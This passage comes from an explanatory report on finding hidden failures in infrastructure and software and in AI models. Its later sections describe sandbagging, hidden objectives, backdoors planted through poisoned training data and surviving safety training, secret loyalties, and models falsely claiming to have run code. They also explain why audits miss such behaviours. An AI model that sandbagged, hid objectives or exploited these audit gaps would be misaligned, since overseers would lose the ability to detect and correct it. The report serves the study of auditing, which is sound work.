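On 2 December, Bedford's account of the cause was still preliminary, and he said that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. No one had publicly explained why the Amarillo equipment had caused no trouble for three weeks. L3Harris had asked a router manufacturer, which it did not name, to modify its software. HPE said it was not that manufacturer, and Cisco, which made the older routers, did not respond to Burke's questions.

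Duffy also told senators that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to review them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it.

The FAA had some warning that a router problem could spread. Bedford told Congress about a similar but smaller outage in November 2009 (Burke gives the year as 2010), after which the agency introduced procedures for changing the network safely. He said he did not think the procedures had been effective.

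### Did AI bug discovery cause the November outages?

After so many outages in one week, people looked for a common cause. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said companies were patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of flaws in the preceding months, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them.

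The argument is plausible. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one would be 0.6% with 60 fixes and 11% with 1,200. These percentages are only illustrative, since companies usually install many fixes together, but the risk could rise a lot even if each fix were as safe as before. Rushed fixes are probably less safe, because engineers have less time to find hidden interactions.

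Whether this happened in November is a separate question. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists the causes that most of the organisations gave. Only the outage of the National Security Agency's internal network, which is not on his list, has direct public evidence of a link to urgent patching:

| Outage | Stated cause | Evidence of a link to urgent patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Defect from a July change, with three other conditions | None. Microsoft ruled out a connection with AI |
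| Air traffic control, 13 November | Router installation | None. The old copper line was due to be discontinued |
| Workday, 13 November | Recovery services connected to live databases | None |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Unspecified technology problem | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in its own hardware systems | None |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Unclear, because the update may or may not have fixed a security flaw |
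| National Security Agency, 17 November | Patches for PHP, a programming language | Clayton's statement, supported by unnamed sources |

In the NSA case, Clayton said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, and that on 21 October the NSA and two other US agencies had told organisations to patch them immediately. But the NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". In *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), a source confirmed the PHP explanation but left open whether AI or a person had found the flaw. There is therefore fairly good evidence that patching caused this outage, but weaker evidence that AI led to it by helping to find the flaws.

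Clayton's later statements were broader. On 18 November he told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Phillips, *National intelligence director*, 2026). Four days later he told CNN that old systems needed upgrades for performance and security, and that the upgrades would cause interruptions (quoted in Townhall, *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages*, 2026). This explanation fits more of the outages, but we can learn much less about AI from it. Organisations change their systems constantly, so almost any outage will follow some upgrade or maintenance work.

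The cluster of outages is also weak evidence by itself. After the Microsoft and FAA outages made headlines, journalists probably paid more attention to smaller failures, such as the one at United Airlines, which affected fewer than 150 flights. To test Clayton's claim, someone would have to count outages of a given size over many months and check whether those caused by security patches had become more common.

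If patching proves to be a growing cause, slowing it down would leave known flaws open for longer. One alternative is to rush only the most important fixes. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. Defenders who rushed only the fixes for those would have more time to test the rest, but they would have to identify them before the attacks began. The count also leaves out any attacks that nobody has detected.

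## Which methods find hidden functions, and how well do they work?

Engineers can test idle safeguards on a schedule, search designs for dangerous interactions, choose tests that cover many combinations of settings, and break parts of a live system on purpose. All of these methods require some idea of where to look, but some require much less than others.

### Testing safeguards on a schedule

The formula for the standby pump applies to any idle safeguard. If an alarm fails once every M years on average and engineers test it every T years, the share of the time that it is broken without anyone knowing is

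unavailability ≈ T / (2M)

An alarm that fails on average once every 10 years (M = 10) and is tested every year will be out of action about 5% of the time. If the plant needs the alarm once in 20 years, it will fail to give warning about once in 400 years. With monthly tests, that falls to about once in 4,800 years.

This assumes that the emergency doesn't itself disable the alarm and that the test finds every fault. The button on a smoke alarm may test the horn and the battery but not whether smoke sets off the alarm. If a yearly test finds 90% of faults, and the other 10% remain until the owner replaces the alarm after 20 years, the alarm doesn't work about 13% of the time. Testing every month would lower that only to about 10%, so a more thorough test would help more than a more frequent one.

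Testing can also make the alarm unavailable. If each test takes it out of service for d years, the total unavailability is about T/(2M) + d/T, which is lowest when T = √(2Md). For four-hour tests, the best interval is about five weeks, and the alarm is then unavailable about 1% of the time. Running the same tests daily would disable it for a sixth of the time.

If a system has two alarms, it helps to test them on different days. If engineers test both once a year, moving one test by six months reduces the time when neither works by three-eighths. A technician is also less likely to make the same mistake on both.

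Scheduled testing works only for functions that someone has listed for testing. Feeding two different angle-of-attack readings to the 737 MAX would have shown that its AOA Disagree alert didn't work, but no such test could have revealed an interaction that nobody had thought of.

### Searching a design for hazards

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which traces the consequences of each possible failure, is a good way to find single points of failure. But it usually considers one failure at a time, and it starts from a fault inside a part.

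Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from commands. Analysts draw a diagram of which parts control which others, and ask whether each command could be dangerous in any of four ways:

- It doesn't come when the system needs it.
- It comes when it should not.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

They then look for ways each of these could happen, including some in which every part works as specified. For the Mars Polar Lander, one dangerous command would be "stop the engines" given too early. Asking why the software might wrongly conclude that the spacecraft had landed leads analysts to the sensors in the legs. Somebody still has to know that unfolding the legs can trigger those sensors, but NASA's engineers did know, so asking the question might have been enough to reveal the problem.

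Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group used all three methods, each on a different system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that the groups wrote down:

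| Method | Average share of requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report a "recall" figure for each method, which normally means the proportion of real items that the method finds. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that they divided each method's count by the total for all three methods. The experiment therefore shows which method produced the longest list, but not how many hazards each method missed. Each average also comes from only three group reports, by students with little experience of safety analysis.

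*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), a case study of a car's collision-avoidance system, found a smaller difference, with 21 hazards from FMEA and 22 from STPA. After allowing for hazards that STPA combined and FMEA listed separately, the paper's table shows 11 hazards found by both methods, 11 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, but FMEA found about as many software hazards.

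STPA found 11 of FMEA's 19 hazards, or 58%. If it also found 58% of all the hazards in the system, the 22 it found would make the total about 38. The two methods found 30 between them, so they missed roughly eight. The true number missed is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard to find with one method is often hard to find with the other. Neither method found any hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this was because the system involves little human input, but it does rely on drivers responding to a warning.

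Using both methods therefore seems better than choosing one. Other comparisons also suggest that finding more hazards takes more time. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that STPA with a security extension could identify more hazards in an autonomous boat than a variant of FMEA, but could take longer. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards in a system with learned components. An extended version found more and took longer, but the researchers who compared them had designed the extended version.

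All these methods work from diagrams, which may leave out a part that everything else shares. Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann (2021), in *ALFRED*, give the example of a radio-controlled car with two ultrasonic sensors that detect obstacles. Their fault trees connect components through the signals they exchange. The battery exchanges no signals, so it doesn't appear, although both sensors need its power. If L and R are failures of the two sensors and B is a failure of the battery, the tree for missing an obstacle should change from

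T = L AND R

to

T = (L AND R) OR B

Höfig and colleagues add links for such dependencies and generate the corrected tree automatically. This saves work and prevents some omissions, but an engineer still has to know about the dependency and draw the link.

### Covering many combinations with a few tests

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied how many conditions have to coincide before software fails. They compared 329 error reports from a data system that NASA was developing with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. None of the failures needed more than six conditions, and most needed only one or two. Of 109 medical-device recalls with enough information to tell, only three involved more than two conditions.

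If this pattern holds, a covering array can expose most such faults without a test of every combination. For three switches, four tests cover every combination of any two:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

In any two columns, all four combinations of on and off appear. Testing all three switches together would take eight tests.

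The reduction in tests grows with the number of switches because each test covers many combinations at once. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches out of 34, and each group of three has eight possible settings, which makes 47,872 combinations to cover. One test covers 5,984 of them, so eight tests would be enough if they never overlapped, but some overlap is unavoidable. Testing every possible setting of all 34 switches would take about 17 billion tests. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) gives figures of 33 tests to cover every three-way combination and 85 to cover every four-way combination.

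Random tests also cover most of the three-way combinations. On average, 33 random tests miss about 1.2% of them, and after 81 the expected number missing is below one. The covering array guarantees complete coverage with fewer than half as many tests, which matters most when each test is slow or expensive.

Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe a subway control system that its manufacturer had tested for two months. Students at the University of Texas at Dallas then tested it for two weeks with covering arrays. The manufacturer's 438 tests had found 7 bugs. The students' 296 tests found 22, although they missed one of the original seven. In another case, a full set of 36,626 tests already existed for how web browsers handle events such as mouse clicks. A four-way covering array found all 72 failures with 1,818 tests, about 5% of the full set, while a three-way array found only 27 of the failures.

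The advantage over random testing was smaller in a third case, a simulated computer network with 31 million possible configurations. A four-way array of 752 tests found 14 configurations in which the network locked up, while 752 random tests found about 12 on average. With fewer tests, random testing did about as well. Since about 12 in 752 random configurations locked up, the share in the whole system is probably around 1.6%, or almost half a million configurations. The tutorial concludes that the risk of choosing a bad configuration by accident is low, but it divides the 14 by all 31 million configurations, most of which were never tested.

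Testers can cover the order of events in a similar way. Six events can happen in 720 orders, but ten tests are enough to include every order of any three of them. Two tests are enough to include both orders of every pair, if the second test runs all six events in the reverse order of the first.

However, the evidence on how many conditions a failure needs is biased toward failures that need few. A failure that needs eight conditions will rarely happen, and engineers may not be able to diagnose it when it does, so it is less likely to appear in the data. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on complex sequences of events. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary by NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, says the method is not guaranteed to find all defects.

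The bigger problem is choosing what to vary. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo classify the Ariane 5 failure as one triggered by a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. A covering array limited to Ariane 4's velocities would not have exposed it, however many combinations it included. The Boeing 787's counter would have passed every test that did not include running for 248 days.

When a test fails, engineers still have to find the combination of switch settings that caused the failure, and a single test of 34 switches contains thousands of possible causes. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) discusses *locating arrays*, which are sets of tests large enough for the pattern of passes and failures to identify the combination.

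### Breaking live systems on purpose

A test environment never copies a live system completely, so some companies cause failures in the live system itself, a practice called *chaos engineering*. Netflix began with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes the method as an experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that customers start per second. They predict that it will stay steady, cause a failure and check whether the prediction was right.

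*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Google's engineers, describes one such test. Chubby, a service that helps programs coordinate their work, failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. Google now shuts Chubby down deliberately in any quarter when real failures haven't caused enough downtime, so that teams discover these dependencies early.

Testing for hidden dependencies can itself cause an outage. In another test at Google, engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. The test revealed the hidden dependencies, but within minutes users inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers tried to undo the change and only then discovered that their rollback procedure didn't work. It took about an hour to restore access fully.

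Companies usually reduce this risk by exposing only a small share of users to the experiment and stopping it if service gets worse. But a small experiment can miss a cascade. At Microsoft 365, switching off 1% of the servers would have raised the load on the rest by only about 1%, which might not have triggered the defect, and switching off enough servers to reproduce the outage could have caused a real one.

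Companies also tend to rehearse the failures they expect. Facebook regularly practised losing a data centre or a whole region. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected the network that joined all its data centres, and its services went down worldwide. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, wrote afterwards that Facebook had never rehearsed losing that network.

### Following requests through a system

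*Dependency tracing* is safer because it only observes the system. The first service to receive a request gives it an identification number, and every other service that works on the request records the same number. Engineers can then see which services the request used, in what order and for how long. *Dapper* (Sigelman et al., 2010) describes how an advertising team used Google's tracing system to find that many of the team's programs were reading from a main database when they could have used a copy. This unnecessary dependency was easy to miss because the programs got correct answers either way.

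Tracing records only what happens, so it misses shared power supplies and backup paths that nobody has used. It can also easily miss rare paths, because busy systems record only a sample of requests. An early version of Dapper recorded one in 1,024. At that rate, a service used by one request in a million would appear in the traces only about once per billion requests.

*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro et al., 2016) describes software that combined tracing with fault injection at Netflix. The software used traces of successful requests to identify failures that might make a request fail, and tested only those. Starting the Netflix app involved about 100 services, so there were about 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of failures, but the software needed only about 200 experiments and found several previously unknown weaknesses. It could analyze only services that appeared in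 the traces.

### What past outages suggest testing

Studies of past failures can help engineers decide what to test first. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a smaller error and then handled it badly.

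Many of the mistakes were simple. Some error handlers did nothing or contained only a note to finish them later, and others shut down the whole system after a minor fault. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. They also found that engineers could reproduce almost all of the 198 failures on three machines or fewer, so engineers can expose many serious faults in large systems without a large test. However, the sample leaves out failures that users didn't report, and failures that depend on very heavy traffic may be harder to reproduce.

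In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi and colleagues collected news and public reports of 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 to find out why services with redundancy still went down. They concluded that recovery depends on three steps all working: the system has to detect the failure, switch over correctly and have a working backup. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, recovery succeeds only 86% of the time. Testing the backup alone would leave the other two steps unchecked. Many of the reports gave no cause, so the study is better at identifying the weak steps than at showing how common each one is.

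Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied 120 failures in the interactions between seven open-source systems that companies often run together. One involved Flink, which processes data, and YARN, which assigns it computing resources. Flink requested resources one unit at a time, but each new request also repeated those still waiting. This caused little trouble in small jobs, which got their resources quickly. In large jobs, the waiting requests built up and Flink requested far more than it needed. Neither team's own tests were likely to find this, because the fault lay in what Flink's programmers assumed about YARN. Tang and colleagues recommend testing such systems together, and found new mismatches when they tested Spark and Hive this way.

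### Can language models find single points of failure?

Much of this work is reading designs and asking what could go wrong, which language models can also do. *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign* (Geissler, Roscher and Trapp, 2024) describes an AI agent that answers questions about a simplified self-driving car. When asked for the single points of failure, the agent listed six components, including the path planner and the GPS. An ordinary program found them by searching the design, and the language model, GPT-3.5, only interpreted the request and called that program.

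This division of work makes sense because an ordinary program can apply the definition of a single point of failure exactly. But the language model can explain the result wrongly. When a user asked for the "critical path", the program looked for the shortest route through the design, and the model described it as the one with the "longest duration". The model also recommended duplicating the component that combines sensor data, and wrote that this would ensure accurate data. A second copy of the same software would not protect against a software error, as Ariane 5 showed. Geissler and colleagues reported correct results for their sample questions, but they didn't measure the agent's error rate.

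A later study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi et al., 2025), gave the model more of the analysis to do, using ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. It found that ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone but could outperform human experts when people worked with it in a suitable way. Newer models may well do better.

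AI models have recently succeeded at finding security flaws, but that success doesn't necessarily carry over to hazard analysis, where results are harder to check. An engineer can often confirm a security flaw by running the attack, but no comparable test can confirm that a design has no more single points of failure. Engineers could better measure a model's ability by giving it designs with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds and how many false ones it reports. Until they do, using a model to add hazards to an analyst's list is safer than using it to remove them.

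### How much can testing prove?

Even if engineers test the right things, they can't confirm a very low failure rate in a reasonable time. Butler and Finelli (1993) explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose a system fails r times per hour on average. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, engineers need a test long enough that a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing:

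e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 / r

Confirming the aviation limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 computers running at once, it would still take 340 years. If the software failed during the test and engineers fixed it, they would have to start again, because the fix might have introduced a new fault. The test conditions would also have to match real use closely, which is hard when the dangerous conditions are rare or unknown.

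More modest reliability claims are practical to test. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours of testing, which 100 computers can complete in less than two weeks.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether several independently written programs could avoid the problem. If the programs failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest level and multiply the failure probabilities. But Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that the programs may not fail independently, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would again take too long.

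Engineers who claim extremely low failure rates therefore also need other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Aviation regulators judge critical software mainly by how carefully its developers specified, reviewed and tested it. That evidence can be strong, but it doesn't measure how often the software will fail.

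## Can hidden functions inside an AI model be found?

Engineers can check aviation software against its specification, but nobody specifies most of what a language model does. Its developers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers called *weights* until the model's outputs resemble the training examples or earn high scores. Auditors have several ways to look for hidden behaviours in the trained model. On the main benchmark of 2026, the best tools found somewhat more than half of the behaviours that researchers had planted. Some methods also flag harmless models.

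### No parts list

Unlike the software of the 737 MAX, a language model has no separate section for each function. One weight can affect answers about cooking, law and programming, and each behaviour depends on a great many weights. Researchers can link some patterns in a model's internal activity to particular concepts, but they can't produce a complete list of what the model does. In a fault tree, the whole model would probably appear as a single basic event.

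The specification is missing for a related reason. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that engineers need machine learning exactly where they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. A developer can still test for something the model should do, such as translating well, but can't list everything it should not do. For example, nobody would think to require that a model never slip French phrases into its answers when a question mentions the sea.

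### Hidden couplings around a model

Sculley and his co-authors worked at Google and wrote years before today's chatbots, mainly about connections between a model and the systems around it. They summed up one problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts delivery times partly from distances that are always 10% too low, and learns during training to compensate. If another team then corrects the distances, the predicted times become too long, even though the distances are now accurate.

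Other programs may also depend on a model without its developers knowing. A team might read the model's predictions from a log file and use them in its own product, so a change to the model would alter that product. Sculley and colleagues suggested restricting access so that such users have to identify themselves.

A model can also affect the data that its developers later use to train it. Suppose an online shop's model decides which of two books to show each visitor. If everyone saw both, 10% would click on book A and 12% on book B:

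1. The shop first shows each book 100 times. Ten people click on A and, by bad luck, only eight on B.
2. The model estimates the rates at 10% and 8%, so it shows everyone A.
3. After 10,000 more visitors, A has about 1,010 clicks from 10,100 showings, which is still 10%. B still has eight from 100.

Retraining on the new data doesn't correct the mistake, because the data contain nothing new about B. Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the predictions for A are accurate. The shop could break the loop by showing a random book to 5% of visitors. Over 10,000 visits, it would then show B about 250 times and get about 30 clicks. B's estimated click rate would rise to 38 out of 350, or 10.9%, and the model would switch to B.

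Feedback loops can also run between systems that have no direct connection. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose models react to each other's trades. Language models have a newer version of this problem, because their training data increasingly include text written by earlier models. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that rare information could gradually disappear from the data, though how much disappears depends on developers' access to new human writing. Their paper is a perspective piece and reports no new measurements.

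### Accidents, planted behaviours and unstated goals

Hidden behaviours inside a model can arise by accident. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes writes that it has run code when it had no means of running any. Ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, and researchers found it only with a large automated search for prompts. Google's Gemma 3 27B produces messages that read like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used both as test cases.

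Somebody can also plant a behaviour through the training data. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training against bad behaviour sometimes hides them instead of removing them. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that around 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Both results appear in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026).

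A model may also pursue a goal that its answers don't disclose, such as getting high scores from the program that grades it during training. Such a goal can arise by accident or be planted, so this category overlaps with the other two. One goal can produce many different behaviours, so an auditor who finds a few of them may still not identify the goal.

### How often do auditors succeed?

In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective of this kind. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. The teams had different kinds of access, so the result doesn't give a success rate for any one method. The exercise also included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

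*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise that included harmless models. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability in a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three harmless ones odd habits to confuse the auditors. A second group had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by questioning the models and examining their internal activity. It identified one sandbagging model but missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging.

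The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Labelling all five as sandbagging would have given the same score. One team and five models are too few to give a general error rate, and the first group was actively trying to defeat the auditors. The exercise does show that skilled people with good access can do badly when some of the models are harmless.

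Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

AuditBench replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which made many more trials possible. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to disclose it. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

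The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had created the models. The agent averaged only 22.2% across all the tools on the hardest group of models.

Even when the agent succeeds, an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to rule out the wrong guesses. If one guess in ten is right, there are nine of these. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

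### Asking a model to describe itself

Researchers have also tried to train models to report their own hidden behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, that made each copy describe its own planted behaviours. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new copy and ask that copy whether it does anything unusual.

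With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. AuditBench now reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be negligible. The adapter also drew out 16 of 52 planted behaviours from a copy of the kind of model Marks and colleagues used, compared with only two without the adapter. But the model's answers never mentioned the goal behind these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the grading program.

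False alarms are a serious weakness. In tests on two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the adapter's answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on models with other planted behaviours. A sandbagging model is therefore about twice as likely to produce such an answer. An auditor who had put the chance of sandbagging at 1% should raise it only to about 2% after one such answer. Many answers together give better evidence, if the auditor knows the normal rate of such answers for similar models.

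Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on seven other planted behaviours. Its success ranged from almost perfect to zero. Where it failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. When they trained a separate adapter for each model instead, the adapters detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of wrong reports. Training these adapters requires the data from the model's last round of training, which an outside auditor may not have.

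### Retraining as a test

Kane and colleagues looked for hidden behaviours by measuring how easily a model learns them. They trained models on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but allowed only a small share of the adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need less change to show it everywhere. They measured

R = score with few weights adjustable / score with all of them adjustable

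where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training.

With 5% of Qwen's weights adjustable, R was 0.64 for false claims of having run code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The earlier automated search had not found the last two behaviours. The share of adjustable weights matters because every model learns the behaviour if the share is too large, and none does if it is too small.

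The method also separated five models with planted behaviours from matching clean ones, after ten kinds of trick prompt had failed to do so. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a suspicion about the behaviour and something to compare the result with. Nobody can be sure that the comparison is clean. For example, Kane and colleagues treated angry outbursts as absent from Qwen partly because a search had found none. They also caution that they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

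### Searching the training data

If someone planted a behaviour, the evidence may still be in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained models that secretly favoured one politician in certain conversations and had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When planted conversations made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for five of the seven that received the highest rating. At 6.25% they accounted for three of five, and at about 3% for one of three.

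These counts are tiny, but they suggest two problems. When 12.5% of the conversations are planted, a random sample of 100 would contain about 12 of them, so the monitor gave its highest rating to fewer than half. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. At that rate, a search of 100 million documents would flag about two million harmless ones, even though an attacker might have planted only 250. Searching works much better on a small dataset from a suspicious source than on all of a model's training data.

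### Examining internal activity

A *probe* is a simple program that looks for a particular pattern, such as one associated with deception, in the numbers a model calculates while it works. In the sandbagging exercise, probes correctly flagged one model, but they also flagged harmless habits such as double negatives. On AuditBench, similar tools helped with the easier models, but on average they did worse than plain chat on models with stronger training against disclosure. Some tools gave the agent accurate clues that it failed to use, while others misled it.

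Other tools translate a model's internal activity into plain language. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on 12 models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The translation contained the word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text, but an auditor would have to pick it out from everything else.

Researchers can also examine the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one such method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a different setting from the one used to calibrate the test. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still detected every model with a backdoor in that trial. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flags almost 40% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance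 of clearing all six.

The approaches differ most in the access they need:

| Approach | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Permission to send it messages. Some techniques also need control over how its answer begins | Misses behaviours with narrow triggers |
| Searching the training data | The data, which often only the developer has | Many false alarms when planted documents are rare |
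| Examining internal activity | A copy of the weights | Harmless habits can look suspicious |
| Retraining the model | The weights, or a service that trains the model for the auditor | The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour |

A company that rents a model over the internet can usually only send it prompts and read its answers. For any other kind of check, it depends on the developer or on an auditor to whom the developer gives access.

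### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged harmful acts in the politician's favour in about 70% of the conversations that met the right conditions. Auditors who had not been told which politician was involved then questioned four of the models using five fixed techniques. None of the 1,800 answers revealed the loyalty, even though some of the auditors knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Models that had not been trained to be loyal also produced no detections, so a clean result gave no information about whether a model was loyal.

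When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique worked up to 17% of the time. An auditor could try many names and conditions, but testing 1,000 names under 100 conditions would mean 100,000 combinations, each needing several conversations.

Random sampling does no better at finding a backdoor with a narrow trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Of 512 samples the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of finding it.

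The value of a clean result depends on how good the audit is. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour before the audit, d the chance that the audit detects one that is there, and f the chance that it accuses a clean model. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the chance p that a model has a hidden function is 10% before an audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. At AuditBench's best overall detection rate of 58%, a clean result lowers that chance to 4.5%. At the 22% average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. If an audit with that 22% rate also wrongly flags a fifth of the models that have no hidden function, a clean result barely changes the chance, lowering it to 9.8%.

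Real detection rates could be higher or lower than these. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually during training, because planting leaves a small, distinct change in the model. But they also trained their models to resist disclosing the behaviours, and a model that developed one by accident may not resist.

Using several methods helps if they miss different behaviours. The AuditBench agent recognized models that deferred to users' mistakes in 17 of 64 investigations with chat alone, and in 41 when it could also read reports from an automated testing program. For models that withheld information to protect animals, adding the reports reduced its successes from 60 to 37. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. As with the independently written programs,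 some cases seem to be hard for every method, so auditors can't multiply the methods' miss rates to estimate how often all of them would fail together.

Auditors can better support narrower claims. A bank could test a model on thousands of its own past loan applications and estimate how often the model makes mistakes on similar ones. That estimate would not cover an application containing a trigger absent from the test cases, so the bank would still need a surrounding system designed on the assumption that the model may misbehave.

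## How can an AI component be kept from bringing down the system around it?

A bank that can't be sure how its loan model will behave can still check the model's answers, limit what the model may do without approval and keep a simpler substitute ready. But something has to trigger these protections, and learned components often fail without any visible sign.

### Plausible wrong answers

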